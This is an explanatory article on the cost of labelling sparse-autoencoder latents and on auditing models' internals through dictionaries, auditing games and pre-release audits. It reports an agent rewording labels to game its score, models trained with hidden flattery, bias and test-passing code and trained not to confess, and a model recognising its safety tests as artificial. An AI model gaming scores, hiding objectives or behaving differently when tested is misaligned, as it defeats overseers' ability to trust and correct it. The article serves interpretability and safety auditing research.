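Advertised prices can be even lower, often because they cover fewer test snippets. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Based on the group's token counts, the Claude figure seems to cover scoring each label on only five examples. With a label that leads the judge to the right answer just 60% of the time, the judge would still get all five right 8% of the time, so five examples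 are too few to separate good labels from mediocre ones. Scoring on 100 examples would cost about 20 times as much.

Actual spending fits this range. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled 540 latents from Llama 3.2 1B and scored them by detection and fuzzing, with 100 examples for each test. This cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. At nine cents per latent, labelling and scoring the live latents in the 34M dictionary would cost about $1.1 million.

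Token prices change quickly, so token counts are a more lasting guide. Fuzzing takes about 19,600 input tokens per latent, or 235 billion for 12 million latents, so each $1 per million input tokens adds $235,000 to the bill. For people who run an open model on their own machine, the limit is time rather than token prices. *Making an LLM interpretability playground* clamps each latent to its observed maximum and has Google's open model Gemma 4 26B judge whether the resulting text fits the label. This is a rough version of the clamping test, which detection and fuzzing leave out. It takes about two seconds per latent, so one machine at that speed would need about nine months for 12 million.

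### Between a cheap label and a deep dive

An AI agent can run more of the steps in a deep dive. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for studying latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. The agent reads examples from the whole activation range, looks at the tokens the latent promotes, and forms a hypothesis. It then writes texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, and edge cases meant to break the hypothesis. It can also steer the model, and it revises the label as results come in.

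Each latent cost $0.39–$1.70. At these rates, all 3,636 usable latents in A/1 would cost $1,400–$6,200, and the alive latents in the 34M dictionary would cost about $5–20 million. Human deep dives would cost far more, but the agent has no tools to search for a matching neuron or for a counterpart in a second model.

Spending more also didn't reliably lead to more investigation. In one run, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%. On 27 latents, its labels averaged 81.6%, slightly below the 83.8% for labels from Delphi, the one-shot pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released.

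Checking the results would still take people a lot of time. Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's labels for 50 latents and judged that 19 failed at least one of their criteria, such as covering most of the latent's activations. If the same share of labels failed across 12 million latents, about 4.6 million would need repair. At ten minutes each, the repairs would take 380 person-years.

Even this requires knowing which labels to repair, and the automated scores are a poor guide. Human experts labeled the same 27 latents after testing prompts and steering the model. Their labels scored 58% on detection, against 85% for Delphi's, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the experts' labels better. The experts had added qualifications to cover weak activations, and these seem to have made the judge less accurate. If people reviewed only the low-scoring labels, they would spend some of their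 time on labels that were already right.

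## How can a dictionary be audited without examining every latent?

Spending ten minutes on each live latent in the 34M dictionary would take about 1,000 person-years, so an auditor has to leave most latents unread. The auditor can read a random sample, rank the latents by some measure and read the top of the list, or have language models check them all, and finding no problems means something different for each method.

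| Strategy | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Problem latents make up less than a certain share of the dictionary | Any particular latent |
| Ranking | The latents that matter most by the chosen measure look harmless | Latents that matter on other prompts or by another measure |
| Automated checks | No latent looks like a problem to the judge model | Latents that the judge misreads |

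The auditor also has to decide what counts as a problem. Claude 3 Sonnet has latents for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, but Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. In the examples below, a problem latent is one that is active where it shouldn't be, such as a deception latent that activates while the model answers ordinary questions.

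### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor reads 300 latents chosen at random from the 12 million alive ones in the 34M dictionary and finds no problem. If 1% of the alive latents were problem latents, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. But 1% of 12 million is 120,000 latents, and any particular latent had only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being sampled.

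| Problem latents among 12 million | Latents to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 120,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | about 36,000 |
| 100 | about 350,000 |
| 1 | 11.4 million |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every problem latent on sight. An auditor who recognises only half of them can rule out a share above 2% rather than 1%, so the dictionary could still contain up to 240,000 problem latents.

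Random samples are much better at measuring common faults. If 60 of 300 random latents have a wrong label, probably 16% to 25% of the labels in the whole dictionary are wrong, whether it has 10,000 latents or 10 million. This estimate is useful to anyone who plans to search the dictionary by label.

### Ranking latents for one question

Most of a dictionary is irrelevant to any one output. In Sonnet's dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a 20-token prompt activates at most about 6,000 of them, or 0.05% of the alive latents in the 34M dictionary.

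Templeton and colleagues found latents mainly by running a prompt about a concept and looking at the most active ones. Latents for punctuation, syntax or particular words often top the list, so they used sets of prompts, kept the latents that were active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. To find a latent for unsafe code, they trained a classifier on latent activations from a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, which led them to latent 1M/570621. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string, a classic security bug.

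Activation shows what a text is about, but an auditor often wants to know what produced an answer, so the team also ranked latents by attribution, their estimated effect on the output. One prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', after which the model should prefer "sad" to "happy" as the next word. The two latents with the highest attributions were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. When the team ranked latents by activation, excluding those that fire on the start of any text, the latent for wanting to be alone still came first, but the next two were for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone".

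Attribution also takes little compute. One backward pass through the model estimates the effect of every active latent, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each latent at each token. On the Kobe Bryant question, ranking by attribution put eight of the ten latents with the largest ablation effects in its top ten, while ranking by activation put only three there. An auditor can therefore use attribution to choose a shortlist of latents and ablate only those.

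These rankings cover only the prompts the auditor tried. If a model misbehaves only after a certain phrase and none of the prompts contain it, the responsible latent will not rank near the top.

A search over labels doesn't require prompts, but it works only if the labels are accurate. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe a latent from a Gemma 2 dictionary that a language model had labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests showed that it responds mainly to informal French, so a search of the labels for "French" would have missed it.

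Label searches can also return too many latents, because one description may fit many unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing whether a description distinguishes the intended property from alternatives. An auditor also usually wants to know whether the model uses the latent, which a label based on activating text can't show.

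### Ranking latents by how much training changed them

To find out what a round of training did to a model, an auditor can rank latents by how much their activations changed. OpenAI's researchers first shortlisted the toxic persona latent this way. The simplest method is to apply one dictionary to the model before and after training, but a dictionary trained on the earlier model may lack latents for anything new the model learned.

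In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore fine-tune the dictionary as well and look at how its latents change. They describe the work as preliminary. Another method uses a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary trained on the activations of both models. Each latent has one direction for each model. A latent counts as exclusive to one model if its direction for that model is long and its direction for the other has a length close to zero.

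Some of these exclusive latents may be artifacts of the method. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, they fire about ten times as often as shared latents, and many are polysemantic. The same gap in firing rate appeared in a toy model with known shared and exclusive concepts when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. It disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. An auditor with too small a dictionary could therefore spend all their reading time on exclusive latents and learn little about how the models differ.

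Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing training objectives aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. This matters because narrow fine-tuning produced broad misbehaviour in the emergent misalignment experiments.

### Agents that run the checks

Agents built on language models can test more latents than people can, and recent studies have begun to compare their judgements with people's. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each latent. The first covers the text that activates the latent, the second its effect on the output, and the third how the two are connected. For example, a latent might fire on "cat" and "kitten" and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

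DAFI tests the first description on matching and non-matching texts, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent does. At least 80% of the texts in each group must behave as predicted. To test the second description, DAFI changes the latent's activation in text that naturally activates it and records which next tokens become more or less likely. A language model judges whether the description fits those tokens and whether the proposed connection is supported. DAFI then revises whatever failed, for up to ten rounds.

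On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, DAFI scored 91.4% on the input test, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. On the output test, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that describes the changed tokens but doesn't revise its description.

Two researchers then rated the proposed connections for 40 latents without seeing the automated scores. One agreed with the agent's pass-or-fail verdict on 38 latents and the other on 37. This is encouraging, but with only 40 latents, 38 agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83% to 99%. The researchers also rated explanations that the agent had already written, which is easier than coming up with the same explanations themselves. When a second language model judged the connections from the same evidence, it disagreed with the first on about 20% of the verdicts. Even a 5% error rate would mean 600,000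 wrong verdicts in a dictionary with 12 million alive latents.

The study also found that 70.7% of latents with reliable descriptions of both their input and output did not promote the same thing that activated them. Most automatic labels describe the activating text, so a search for "deception" would tend to find latents that respond to deception in a text and could miss those that push the model towards deception.

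DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per latent, nearly 40 times as many as fuzzing. For the 3,636 usable latents in A/1, that comes to about 2.8 billion tokens, or $2,800 at $1 per million. For the 34M dictionary, it comes to about 9 trillion tokens and $9 million, excluding the cost of checking the results.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent also revises its labels, but the published results don't show that a typical revision is better than the label it replaces. The agent writes 12 matching and 12 non-matching texts, ranks competing labels by seven automatic measures, and tries to improve on the best ones. A revised label beat the original for 63.5% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could make up to four revisions, and a win by any of them counted. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first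 80% of the time.

The agent's warnings may be more useful to an auditor. When two labels with different meanings fit a latent about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the latent as polysemantic. It did this for a latent where a label about code and equations fit about as well as one about medical research terms.

### Auditing games

Accurate labels are useful to an auditor only if they help to uncover problems. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to discover it. In a 2025 game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

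The success of three teams out of four doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. Researchers can't rerun the game with the same people and no latents, because those people already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can play as often as needed. One of its agents found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models, so the usefulness of latents has to be judged against simply talking to the model.

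AuditBench makes that comparison on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The team ran this test 16 times for each model and tool.

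For the latent tool, the team ran 50 generic prompts through each model and recorded the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removed tokens whose latents had no common theme, and the agent received the rest.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the target model to continue. Latents helped little with any of the four types of training.

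Latents did make a large difference in one case. The agent uncovered a model's trained scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with latents. If latents made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time for a single model, but with 56 models one such gap could easily appear by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the list included latents for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about AI policy. However, the agent uncovered the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when it used the tool that generates text openings.

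A second case, the model that cheated on coding tests, shows that a correct latent can fail to help. The list included latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model wrote answers to fit the tests. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one. A more capable agent or a human expert might have made the connection, so the benchmark measures what one fairly small model can do with latents, not the most anyone could do.

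### What Anthropic read before releasing its models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how Anthropic used latents in an audit of the model's internals before release. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a frontier model.

The team trained a dictionary on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the dictionary reconstructed activations about equally well at other points in training. They then compared each latent's average activation in an early version of the model with its average in the final one.

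The system card lists the ten latents that rose most on each of six sets of prompts, giving 60 entries with 44 different labels. People wrote 5 of those labels, and an automatic pipeline wrote the rest. The team interpreted latents from the text that activates them and from their logit weights, without the later checks of a deep dive. The latents' identification numbers run past one million, so the published lists cover fewer than one latent in 20,000.

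Even this short list led the researchers to a weakness in their behavioural tests. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the latents that rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set of tests, activations were measured only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise there. The researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests as artificial. When they suppressed internal representations related to this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased in some scenarios, although the model still did no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

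The list contained no latents for deception or secrecy. Anthropic describes its experiments as "far from airtight" and says that this absence doesn't rule out strategic deception. One reason for caution is that the ranking averages over tokens. A latent that rises by 50 on one token in 10,000 rises by 0.005 on average, so it ranks far below a formatting latent that rises by 0.1 on every second token, which averages 0.05. On random chat questions, the latents that rose most were largely about conversation formatting. The list also omits any latent that was equally active in the early version.

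Later audits continued to use latents alongside other methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists them among the interpretability methods it tried for investigating the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a dictionary on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model and used attribution to pick out latents that affected the output. Their labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Attribution avoids the averaging problem because a latent that matters on a single token can still rank first for that output, but someone must already have found an output worth explaining.

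### Concepts that have no latent

All of these strategies examine only the latents that a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues tested how complete Sonnet's dictionaries are by looking for latents for every member of a known family of concepts. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then labeled each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists would barely pass if it added "especially Richard Feynman" and would fail otherwise.

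Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34M dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept has a latent depends closely on how often it occurs in the training data. The team checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the 34M dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

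This is probably because a dictionary has a limited number of latents and training minimises the average loss. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens improves the reconstruction of only those tokens, so using it for something common reduces the loss more. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to include a concept that rare, over 80 times as many as are alive in the 34M dictionary. If the autoencoder also has to see each concept a certain number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in the same proportion.

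An auditor could instead train a dictionary on text in which the concept is common. It's unclear whether this would work. The dictionaries and Sonnet learned from similar mixtures of text, so the study doesn't show whether the concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in Sonnet's is what matters. Extra text should help if the dictionary's data matters, but if Sonnet's does, the model may not represent a rare concept strongly enough for any dictionary to find it. The auditor would also have to know in advance which concept to look for.

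A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could specify together. An auditor who read those two latents separately would find nothing about New York City. A harmful plan could also appear as several harmless latents active at the same time. The dictionaries may also miss some information altogether, since they covered only the middle layer and didn't capture everything there.

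The borough result gives a rough idea of how much a clean search should reassure anyone. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model represents some dangerous concept, and that a represented concept has a 60% chance of having its own latent. If a perfect search of the dictionary finds nothing, the probability falls to

```
0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%
```

For a much rarer concept, with a 5% chance of having a latent, the same clean search lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9.5%.
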